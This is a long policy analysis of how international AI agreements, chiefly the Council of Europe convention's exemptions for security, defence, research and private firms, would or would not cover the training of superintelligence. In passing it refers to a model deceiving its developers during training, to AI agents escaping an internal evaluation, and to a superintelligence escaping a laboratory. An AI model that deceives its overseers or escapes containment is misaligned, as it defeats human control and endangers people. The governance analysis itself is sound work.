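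The Accord also lacks the most important part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop a model if its risks are too high. It sets no level of risk at which training must end. A campaigner could sensibly argue that the duty to fix problems has the same effect, because a company would have to abandon a model if monitors found during training that it was deceiving its developers and nobody knew how to stop it. But the board committee would decide whether a problem was serious enough and whether the company had fixed it.

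Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord creates no legal duties, but the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. A law based on the Accord would make audits compulsory but would need a further clause to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

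### Whether the US–China dialogue could take up the building of superintelligence

Of the four agreements, only the dialogue provides for further talks between governments on the risks of AI. It is broad enough to cover whether to build superintelligence, and it brings together the two countries whose companies lead the field. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give the same two countries control of its Executive Council. Two governments can also agree on an agenda more easily than the UN's 193 members.

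Some official remarks leave open the possibility of talks on superintelligence. Bessent said in November that progress in "SI" would increase the need for the two countries to work on "new areas of risk management". Xi told Trump in September that the two sides could continue to discuss risks and benefits and jointly guard against misuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw value in the summit's working groups, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

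Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. Stan reports that Kratsios wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His remark does not rule out a deal between two countries, which is not quite global governance. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The topics Bessent expected for Shenzhen, testing before release and human command, also concern models that companies have already built or nearly finished.

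China has given little sign of wanting limits either. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China presents its dialogue with the US as a way of advancing AI. Xi also emphasizes misuse rather than loss of control.

Mutual suspicion may be the larger obstacle. Before the summit, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, while Chinese leaders called Amodei's warnings fearmongering intended to help the United States. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

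Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years when they agreed on the hotline in June 1963, so it did not lead to the treaty banning most tests that they signed that August. The United States and China, by contrast, have not announced any negotiations on limiting how capable AI may become.

The dialogue could therefore cover whether to build superintelligence, but there is no good evidence that either government plans to raise the question. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agenda that included self-improving AI or approval before training would be a real change, unlike another promise to discuss "Super Intelligence".

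## What is exempt: national security, defence, research and private companies

The Council of Europe convention mostly does not cover the stage at which a rule requiring approval before training would apply. Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, exempts national security, national defence and research on unreleased AI systems. It also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all of the most capable AI.

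The convention has no rule on building superintelligence, but its exemptions limit the general duties that a government or court could otherwise apply to a dangerous project. The table is based on the Council of Europe's official text.

| Clause | Activity | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(a) | AI work by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | The whole convention applies | None |
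| 3(1)(b) | AI work by other private companies | Each party must address the risks but chooses how | A party must declare its choice and keep its human rights obligations |
| 3(2) | Protecting national security interests | A party may leave this out | The work must follow international law and respect democratic institutions |
| 3(3) | Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" | The convention does not apply | Testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law stays in |
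| 3(4) | National defence | The convention does not apply | None in the convention |

### National security and defence

Under the security exemption, a government "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security work, but it could choose to apply it to its intelligence services. Other human rights treaties continue to bind it either way. The Council of Europe notes in its explanatory report that security measures that interfere with rights need a basis in law and, where those treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate.

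The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a private company working for an intelligence agency can also be exempt. The convention still covers ordinary police work. It also covers AI with both security and civilian uses, to the extent that the AI is intended for civilian use.

That distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a government wants to use the same model for hospitals and for codebreaking. The treaty covers the hospital work, and the government can exempt the codebreaking, but the explanatory report has no guidance on how to classify the training run behind both. A government that saw superintelligence as a security race would probably try to exempt the whole project. The Conference of the Parties could recommend a narrower reading but could not impose it.

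*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". But it misquotes the clause as covering "national interests" instead of "national security interests". This makes the exemption look wider than it is, because a government could call almost any industrial policy a national interest.

The defence exemption goes further because it applies automatically, with no conditions for governments to meet. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so some exemption for defence was almost unavoidable, whatever governments thought about AI. The explanatory report notes that other international law still applies to military AI. However, an army could build and use a superintelligence without the convention applying at any stage.

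### Research on unreleased systems

The research exemption is also automatic, but it has an exception for "testing or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. If a company ran a similar test in a country bound by the convention, a lawyer could argue that the weak containment put other people's privacy at risk from the start, so the test was never exempt. The company might reply that it had designed the test to be safe. The exception concerns how people carry out a test, so whether a test of a dangerous model is exempt could depend on how well the model is contained.

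It is harder to argue that the exception covers training. A lawyer could call training a "similar activity", since a system that escaped during training could do as much harm as one that escaped during a test. But the negotiators had considered an option that would have clearly covered a dangerous training run. That option, in the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023, exempted research unless people "designed, developed, used or decommissioned" the systems in ways that could interfere with rights. The final text mentions only testing and similar activities, which counts against the wider reading.

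The convention also does not define "made available for use". A company that keeps its most capable model in-house to do research has, in ordinary English, made it available to its staff. However, the explanatory report pairs "making the systems available for use" with "supply" in its list of lifecycle stages, which suggests handing a system to someone else. On that reading, a company could run a superintelligence in its own laboratory and treat the work as exempt research indefinitely. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft was clearer, because its exception to the research exemption covered systems "tested or otherwise used" in risky ways.

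Once a company releases a system, the exemption no longer fully covers the earlier work. According to the explanatory report, the system must then in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. A company that plans to sell a hiring tool therefore has a reason to design it carefully, since a regulator could object to the finished product, but a check after release does not help if a superintelligence escapes during training.

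### Why the research exemption may matter more than the security one

For superintelligence, the convention's research exemption probably matters more than its national security exemption. Critics have concentrated on national security, which makes sense for surveillance and border control. But anyone who builds a superintelligence has to do it through research and development, which Article 3(3) exempts. This exemption applies to every laboratory, whether or not its work is linked to security, and requires no government decision. Even if a country gave up the security exemption entirely, a company there could still train a superintelligence outside the convention, provided that its tests were safe enough.

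The best argument for worrying more about the security exemption is that governments may not leave superintelligence to companies. A government could take over a promising project or declare it secret. The security exemption would then cover the project even after training, when the research exemption might have ended, and the security exemption has no exception for risky tests. If armies or intelligence agencies build the most capable systems, the exemptions for security and defence will matter more. But in late 2026 companies lead the field, and they do most of this work for commercial reasons.

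Without the research exemption, parties would have had to keep training consistent with human rights under Article 4 and assess its risks under Article 16, though the treaty would still have had no rule on building superintelligence. A court asked to stop a dangerous training run could have relied on a treaty on AI as well as the older human rights treaties.

The drafters knew that waiting for release has drawbacks, and wrote in their commentary on Article 13 that certain risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage". Article 13 applies despite the research exemption, but it does not oblige any laboratory to work under supervision.

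### Private companies and the three declarations

A company that acts for a public authority, for example under a contract to assess benefit claims, falls under the whole convention. For all other companies, a party can either apply the duties and principles in Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Under the explanatory report, these measures can be administrative or even voluntary, so a government might try to meet its legal duty by encouraging companies to follow a code such as the G7's.

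The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) reads the clause more strictly, comparing it to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states but indirectly requires them to protect people from harm by private actors. On this reading, governments must take preventive measures whichever option they choose, and the two options are hard to tell apart. Opinio Juris expresses more concern about the lack of clarity, because private companies play such a large part in developing AI. Stoyanova's reading is legally plausible, but it would still leave each government to decide which measures are enough.

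Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. In October 2026 the Treaty Database listed only three declarations.

| Declared by | Date | Choice | Stages of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | No limit stated |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Other appropriate measures | Not specified |
| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through the EU's AI Act | Placing on the market, making available and using |

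The EU chose the stronger option, but its declaration covers only later stages of a system's life. It applies to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. These activities correspond to supply, deployment and operation in the explanatory report's list of eight stages. The declaration does not mention design, data collection, development or testing. A company could therefore train a very capable model in Europe without doing anything the declaration covers, as long as it did not use or release the model.

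The word "using" might still cover a company that has its current model help build the next one, as with "uses" in Article 16(4). But the EU applies the convention through the AI Act, so the result there would depend mainly on how that law treats internal use. The declaration adds that other EU laws may also help implement the convention.

The EU's omission of development may make little practical difference, since the convention exempts much of that work. The omission matters mainly for testing risky enough to fall outside the research exemption. Article 3(1)(b) requires parties to address risks from private companies throughout an AI system's lifecycle, so a critic could reasonably ask how the EU plans to deal with a careless test of an unreleased model.

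Ukraine promised to take measures "in a manner consistent with the object and purpose" of the convention but did not name any. They could be anything from a licensing law to written guidance. Ukraine also declared that the convention will not apply to territory occupied by Russia until Ukraine regains full control.

Norway's declaration is the widest of the three, though Norway has no developer of frontier models. Any party can change its declaration at any time. If a government did not apply the full convention to companies, the drafters expected it to develop its approach as its regulation evolved.

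### How the exemptions entered the treaty

The published drafts show that the convention's scope narrowed during the negotiations. At the start, it excluded only defence. The first two rows describe the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) and *Revised Zero Draft* (2023).

| Text | Private companies | Research | National security | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Same scope as public bodies | Included | Some individual rights could be restricted | Exempt |
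| January 2023 | Same scope as public bodies | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| July 2023 | Not treated separately | Exempt unless tested or used in risky ways | Restrictions only where existing law allowed them | Same as national security |
| December 2023 | Three options | Several options, including full coverage | Four options | Exempt, as a proposal |
| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how to address risks | Exempt before release, except for risky testing | Optional exemption | Exempt |

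It is difficult to establish exactly who asked for what. Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers in 2025 and learned that they were not public. The best account is in Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews as well as documents.

The United States led the effort to exempt private companies from the convention, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain. American officials could accept binding rules for public authorities and their contractors, but the Biden administration had little legal power to regulate other companies' use of AI. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. Hoxtell concludes that the American approach prevailed, although the Commission secured the requirement that each party declare what it will do about companies.

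Britain's position seems to have been consistent from early on. Unlike several other delegations, it did not call for the convention to cover the private sector in its comments on the Zero Draft, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Article 4 of that draft explicitly covers public and private actors, although Statewatch describes the draft as applying only to the public sector.

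On national security, the two sides were reversed. The United States wanted the convention to cover security uses, partly to prevent governments that abuse human rights from joining and then exempting their own surveillance. EU member states saw security as a national responsibility and had already insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, and the United States eventually gave way. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also links the exemptions for security and defence to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act.

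The research exemption first appeared in the July 2023 draft, marked as a proposal the committee had not yet discussed. Hoxtell reports that governments broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared stifling innovation. They wanted to concentrate on use and deployment, where they thought the risks to rights arise. Civil society groups replied that excluding early research would let developers build harmful systems without scrutiny.

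Hoxtell describes this as a minor dispute compared with those over companies and security. The governments' argument was reasonable for the AI that most people had in mind. An experimental hiring tool, for example, cannot reject a real applicant until an employer uses it. The argument is much weaker for a system that could harm people from inside the laboratory.

### Objections and replies

Civil society groups opposed the exemptions for security and defence throughout the negotiations. A statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, called for a treaty with neither exemption. In March 2024, dozens of organisations signed the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group. The signatories also included the European Broadcasting Union and a European association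 of military unions. The letter warned that the treaty could give companies "a free pass" and demanded that it cover public and private bodies equally, with no blanket exemptions for security or defence. The letter did not mention research.

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, replied that such exemptions are "sensitive but sometimes necessary - even in democratic societies", according to ANSA's *CoE calls for ban on practices that undermine democracy* (2024). That is a fair defence of some secrecy for intelligence work, but it does not explain why the whole convention should stop applying, since human rights treaties already let governments restrict many rights for security reasons within set limits.

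The critics won a partial concession in Article 3(2), which contains the "understanding" that security activities will comply with human rights law. Hoxtell counts this as a success for civil society. But the final wording is looser than three of the December options. Those options covered only "essential" security interests, a word the final text dropped, and allowed the exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law. Under that wording, a government that broke the law could more clearly have lost the exemption.

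The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, took part in the negotiations in the EU delegation. Before the last session, the EDPS (2024) objected that a convention limited to public authorities would contradict the committee's mandate. It also regretted the lack of "red lines", meaning outright bans on unacceptable applications, and suggested the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning as a model.

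The cloning ban would have been a good model for a rule on superintelligence, because it covers even failed attempts in a laboratory. But in its statement the EDPS asked for bans on applications of AI and did not object to the research exemption. Negotiators could have accepted everything in the statement and still left the training of a superintelligence outside the treaty.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed a narrower security exemption. It also urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies when ratifying it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Governments can still do this through their declarations. They cannot use declarations to remove the research exemption, but they can regulate research in national law.

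After the treaty's adoption, ECNL still listed the security exemption first among the treaty's shortcomings in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024).

### The UN's "non-military" limit

The UN General Assembly's main resolution on AI, its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue deal only with AI in the "non-military domain". The Assembly usually discusses military questions in its disarmament committee, and in December 2024 it adopted a separate resolution on military AI. The limit therefore divides up the work and does not exempt armies from existing law. But it means the scientific panel has no mandate to assess a military superintelligence project, even though a superintelligence that escaped from a military laboratory could do as much harm as one that escaped from a company.

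The Assembly did not define "non-military" in these texts. A civilian company's general-purpose model is presumably covered while the company trains it, even if an army might buy it later. It is less clear whether the model is covered if a defence ministry pays for the training.

The UN resolution does not exempt research or private companies, so it covers a laboratory's work on superintelligence more fully than the convention does, but it is only a recommendation.

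The OECD principles, the G7 code and the summit declarations have no clause like Article 3. These texts are not legally binding, so governments had less reason to bargain over exemptions. Phrases such as "as appropriate" also give governments much of the freedom that an exemption would. The lack of exemptions is therefore weak evidence that governments meant these texts to restrict secret or military projects.

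A voluntary text can still be useful at a stage of development that a treaty leaves out. In the Paris Call, companies promised shutdown mechanisms that are meant to work during training and internal use. The convention does not oblige its parties to require such mechanisms for exempt research.

Governments have also issued declarations on military AI. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and summits in The Hague that year and Seoul in 2024 produced a "call to action" and a "blueprint for action". All three are non-binding and mostly concern how armed forces use AI. The American-led declaration, for example, recommends that armed forces be able to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. An army could build a superintelligence consistently with these texts, and with the US–China understanding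 from Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, if it kept people in charge of using it.

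## Who has joined and who is bound

An exemption matters only to a government or company that has joined the document containing it. The United States, China, the EU, Britain, India and France have joined very different sets of documents, and the only treaty among these documents is not yet in force. The table gives the latest membership figure for each document. "Firms" means companies based in a country have signed but its government has not. The EU column covers the EU as an organisation, and a dash means the position is unclear.

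| Document | Members | Date of figure | US | China | EU | UK | India | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which 2 have ratified | November 2026 | Signed | No | Ratified | Signed | No | Through the EU |
| OECD AI Principles | 47, including the EU | May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hiroshima principles and code | 7 countries and the EU | October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
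| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | February 2025 | Firms | Firms | No | No | No | Firms |
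| Paris summit statement | About 60 countries and organisations | February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | After 24 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolutions on AI | All 193 UN members, without a vote | August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not a member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission's president | 21 September 2026 | No | No | Commission only | No | No | No |
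| Paris Call | 9 governments and 9 companies | 9 November 2026 | Firms | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | – | 23 November 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only agreements that all six have joined. The UN resolutions come close, but the General Assembly adopted them without a vote, so some governments may have been unenthusiastic even though none insisted on one. China and India have not joined the OECD principles, although both endorsed a G20 text in 2019 that borrowed heavily from them.

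### The convention's legal status

The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. By the end of November 2026 it had two, according to the Council of Europe's monthly log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, the first member state to do so, on 28 October.

Three more signatories therefore have to ratify, and at least two of them must be member states. If all three did so before the end of December, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, just under 31 months after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which also needed five ratifications, including at least three by member states, took slightly longer, from November 2001 to July 2004. Its 1981 data protection convention took more than four years.

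The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's "first Party". Under the Vienna Convention, however, a party is a state for which the treaty is in force. This treaty is not yet in force, so strictly speaking it has no parties. For now, the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina are in much the same position as the other signatories.

The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories: the EU, fifteen of the organisation's member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). None of the signatories is in Africa. No EU country has signed separately, but under EU law an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states in matters within the EU's powers. France will be bound in this way. Only four of the Council of Europe's 46 members are neither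 signatories nor among the 27 EU countries: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

The next ratifications will probably come from the fourteen other member states that have signed. Switzerland is one candidate, since participants at a conference in Zurich in September discussed how the country could implement and ratify the convention. American ratification looks much less likely. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, and a treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

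China and India cannot currently sign the treaty. Only Council of Europe member states, the EU and the outside countries that helped draft it may do so. The Council of Europe lists eleven outside participants, of which Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed. Under Article 31, any other country can join only after the treaty is in force and every existing party has agreed to invite it.

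### How many endorsed the New Delhi declaration

News reports differ on how many have joined the New Delhi declaration, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit. Some reports count only countries, while others include two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

By 21 February, 86 countries and the two organisations had endorsed the text, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the same total as 88 "countries and international organizations", which is easy to misread as 88 countries. Two days later, MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the total at 89. This matches the list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, which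 includes Bangladesh, one of the countries that joined late. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The fullest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 entries because it also includes Colombia. The best count of endorsers is therefore 90 countries and two organisations.

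### Who signed the two calls of autumn 2026

The Call for Control had 22 signatories when the President of Finland published it on 21 September. Twenty-one of them represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the other is the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Australia. The Call is still open for endorsement, so the number may have grown.

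According to Government.nl, nine governments signed the Paris Call seven weeks later: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of them had also signed the Call for Control. Germany had signed the Call for Control but did not sign the Paris Call.

The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes video software. Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Their absence matters more than the absence of most governments would, because the most useful new promise in the Paris Call is that developers will be able to shut down a model during training. Google has not made that promise, though it has one of the strongest claims of any company to be near the frontier.

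### Countries outside every initiative

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at membership from the opposite direction in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). It took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many countries had joined each:

- the OECD AI Principles
- the G20 AI principles
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention
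- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were party to all seven initiatives. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The advisory body used "party" loosely, since six of the initiatives created no legal duties and the seventh was a drafting group.

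More countries have joined since then. A comparison of the membership lists suggests that 29 of the 90 countries behind the New Delhi declaration had been in none of the seven, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Uzbekistan. Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which had also been in none, signed the Paris Call. More than 80 countries still have not joined any of the summit declarations or leaders' calls, though they have a seat in the UN's Global Dialogue, which did not exist in 2024.

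The improvement is smaller for superintelligence, because most of the newcomers joined a declaration that does not mention the risks of AI. None of the 118 countries can yet sign the convention, because it is so far open only to countries that helped draft it, which the 118 by definition exclude. The government of Bangladesh, for example, has more opportunities to discuss AI than it had two years ago, but no more power over a training run in another country.

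### A private company in California

To see how membership and exemptions work together, suppose that in December 2026 a company in California, a defence ministry in Norway and a company in China each begin training a system meant to be superintelligent. None plans to release its system before it is finished.

The convention places no obligations on the Californian company. The United States has not ratified it, and the US duty not to defeat the convention's purpose would hardly require stopping a training run, since the convention exempts most research before release. Because of that exemption, US ratification would also change little. It would matter mainly if the company tested the system carelessly, and even then the US government could choose its own measures for private companies.

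OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted more of the voluntary texts than other companies. Under the Seoul commitments, they should set a threshold for intolerable risk and abandon a model if they cannot keep its risk below that threshold. Under the Paris Call, they need a way to halt a training run, and under the White House Accord, an outside auditor should check their controls. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, but not the Paris Call.

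Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to build superintelligence, is not on any of the three lists of signatories. Such a company would still fall under the OECD principles and the G7 code, which are meant for all developers of the relevant kinds of AI. It should manage the risks of training, prepare ways to override the system, and not develop it in ways that pose substantial risks, but the company itself would judge whether it had met these standards.

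If a US company began training a superintelligence, none of the international documents would require it to ask for permission, and other governments could do little except complain. Canada's prime minister signed the Call for Control, but the United States did not, and the institution that might convene governments does not exist. China might receive a warning through the new incident channel if the system escaped, but it would have no right to a warning when training began. The US government could intervene under its own law, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models.

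### A defence ministry in Norway

Norway is a hard test case because it has joined more of the relevant texts than most countries. When it signed the convention, it made the widest of the three declarations on private companies. It also led the Call for Control with Finland and signed the Paris Call.

The convention would not apply to the ministry's project even if Norway ratified it and it entered into force, because national defence is outside its scope. Hiring a company to do the training would not change this. The UN's main resolution on AI does not apply either, since it covers only non-military systems.

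The OECD principles have no exemption for defence, and the G7 meant its code for public bodies as well as companies. If the ministry followed both, it would assess the risks throughout training and make sure people could shut the system down. Norway's prime minister has also declared in the Call for Control that AI must remain under human control, with no exception for armies. An opposition politician could quote that sentence in parliament and ask how the ministry planned to control a superintelligence, and the government would have a political but not a legal obligation to answer.

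The Paris Call is harder to apply. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but in this case those authorities would be Norwegian and could exempt the armed forces. The promise about shutdown mechanisms applies to "developers of frontier models". A ministry that trains a frontier model is a developer in the ordinary sense, but Norway signed as a government, so it could argue that the promise was meant for companies.

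The firmest legal duty comes from Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which Norway has ratified and which does not mention AI. When a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Unlike most of the AI documents, Article 36 clearly applies before the weapon or method exists. But the ministry's lawyers would have to consider only whether using the system would be lawful, not whether building it was too dangerous. If the ministry wanted the system for planning or logistics, the lawyers might conclude that it was not a weapon or method of warfare.

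### A company in China

China has not signed the convention, the OECD principles, the G7 code or either of the autumn calls. It did join the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations. Of the three, only the Bletchley declaration describes dangers that resemble those of superintelligence, and it mainly calls on developers to test their systems. China also accepted the UN resolution, which encourages risk testing during development. The Chinese government could follow both the Bletchley declaration and the UN resolution and still let the company finish its training run.

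As in California, the company's own signature matters more than its government's. Zhipu.ai and MiniMax have signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise not to build, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not. If Zhipu.ai were the one building superintelligence, it would have made a more relevant promise than the Norwegian ministry, even though Norway has joined far more documents than China.

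Outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to that promise. METR found no published safety policy from any Chinese company by March 2025, so there was no public threshold to compare a training run with. The Chinese government could advise the company on its threshold, but might be more interested in catching up with the United States than in stopping. Other countries could not demand to see the company's risk assessment. They would probably hear about the project, if at all, through journalists, spies or the company's announcements.

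### Whether wide membership weakened the texts

These results may occur because governments weaken a text until nearly everyone can accept it. The last two summits fit this explanation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with 90 others. Daily Sabah reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, and Fortune found the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

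The negotiations on the convention provide better evidence, because researchers have documented some of the bargaining. As Hoxtell describes, the United States largely got its way on private companies, and it then signed. More than two years later it has not ratified, so the other governments gave up automatic coverage of companies for a signature that creates almost no duties. They may have thought this worthwhile to keep the country with most of the leading developers involved. But EU governments wanted the national security exemption for their own reasons, so some of the weakening had nothing to do with attracting members.

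Small groups have often failed to produce stronger texts than large ones, which suggests that large numbers are not the main cause of weak texts. The seven G7 countries could not agree on a joint declaration about advanced AI at Evian. At Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries and the EU described severe risks in detail, while the leaders of ten countries and the EU did not describe any. The Bletchley text, joined by 28 countries including the United States, China and India, warns of catastrophic harm more strongly than either Seoul text. The 20 countries behind the Call for Control proposed an international institution and capability thresholds in autumn 2026, whereas the nine governments that signed the Paris Call proposed neither.

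Older treaties also show that a flat ban can attract almost every country. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and does have inspectors, so governments will also accept a ban that is checked. Both treaties may be weak precedents for AI, because most governments had little to lose by giving up these weapons, whereas many hope to grow richer or safer through more capable AI.

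A treaty can also begin with firm duties and few members, then grow. Parties to the Cybercrime Convention must make hacking a crime and help one another with investigations. The convention now has more than 75 parties, and governments are still joining 25 years after it opened. The Seychelles joined in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and Kazakhstan followed in October. Growth at that speed would be too slow for superintelligence if the shorter forecasts of its arrival are right, but it shows that a treaty does not need every government's agreement at the start.

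The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that a text tends to become weak on a point when it needs the consent of a government whose own companies or agencies would have to change what they do. Few of the governments that signed the Call for Control have a leading AI developer, so they could propose thresholds without having to change much themselves. American agreement to the same proposal would matter more than signatures from another fifty countries without a leading developer.

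## Why the documents are silent and what the silence means

No government has yet accepted an international rule on whether anyone may build superintelligence. By default, the lack of a rule in international law favours governments that want to build it or let companies build it, although some general duties may still limit them.

### The Lotus rule

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. Turkey prosecuted the French officer it blamed, and France objected that Turkey had no right to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges split six to six, so the president's casting vote decided the case. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed," the majority wrote. They looked for a rule that prohibited the prosecution,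 found none, and concluded that Turkey had acted lawfully.

Lawyers derive the Lotus rule from this judgment: a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. Suppose Japan complained to an international court that the United States was letting a company train a superintelligence. Japan would have to identify a rule against the training, and none of the documents on AI contains one.

Some judges and scholars think the Lotus rule is out of date. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, agrees with them about the theory behind the judgment but defends the presumption itself. The judges of 1927 assumed that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. That is no longer true, for at least three reasons:

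- Customary law, which grows out of widespread practice that governments accept as law, can bind a state that never agreed to it.
- A few "peremptory" norms, such as the ban on torture, bind every state and override treaties.
- The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members.

But as Vöhringer shows, the ICJ still begins by looking for a prohibition. In 1986 it held that only rules a state has accepted can limit how heavily it arms itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it wrote that the illegality of certain weapons "does not result from an absence of authorization". Some scholars read the same opinion as a retreat from the Lotus rule, because the judges could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Vöhringer replies that the court had already found general prohibitions and was unsure only about an exception to them,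 so there was no gap in the law for the Lotus rule to fill.

None of the three exceptions currently covers superintelligence. The Security Council has not adopted a decision on it, and no peremptory norm addresses it. A customary ban could develop if many countries prohibited superintelligence and treated the prohibition as a legal duty, but that process has barely begun. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain, though bills do not yet carry much weight as state practice. A state can also exempt itself from a custom by objecting consistently while the custom is forming, and American officials have already recorded their objections at the UN.

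The Lotus rule leaves a government as free to ban superintelligence as to allow it, and gives nobody a lasting right to build it. If the United States changed its policy next year, no company, American or foreign, could cite any of the AI documents against the change.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The Lotus rule applies only where no prohibition exists, and a prohibition can be very general. One candidate is a state's duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other countries. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the American border, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. A similar issue would arise if an AI system escaped from a laboratory in California and damaged hospitals in Brazil.

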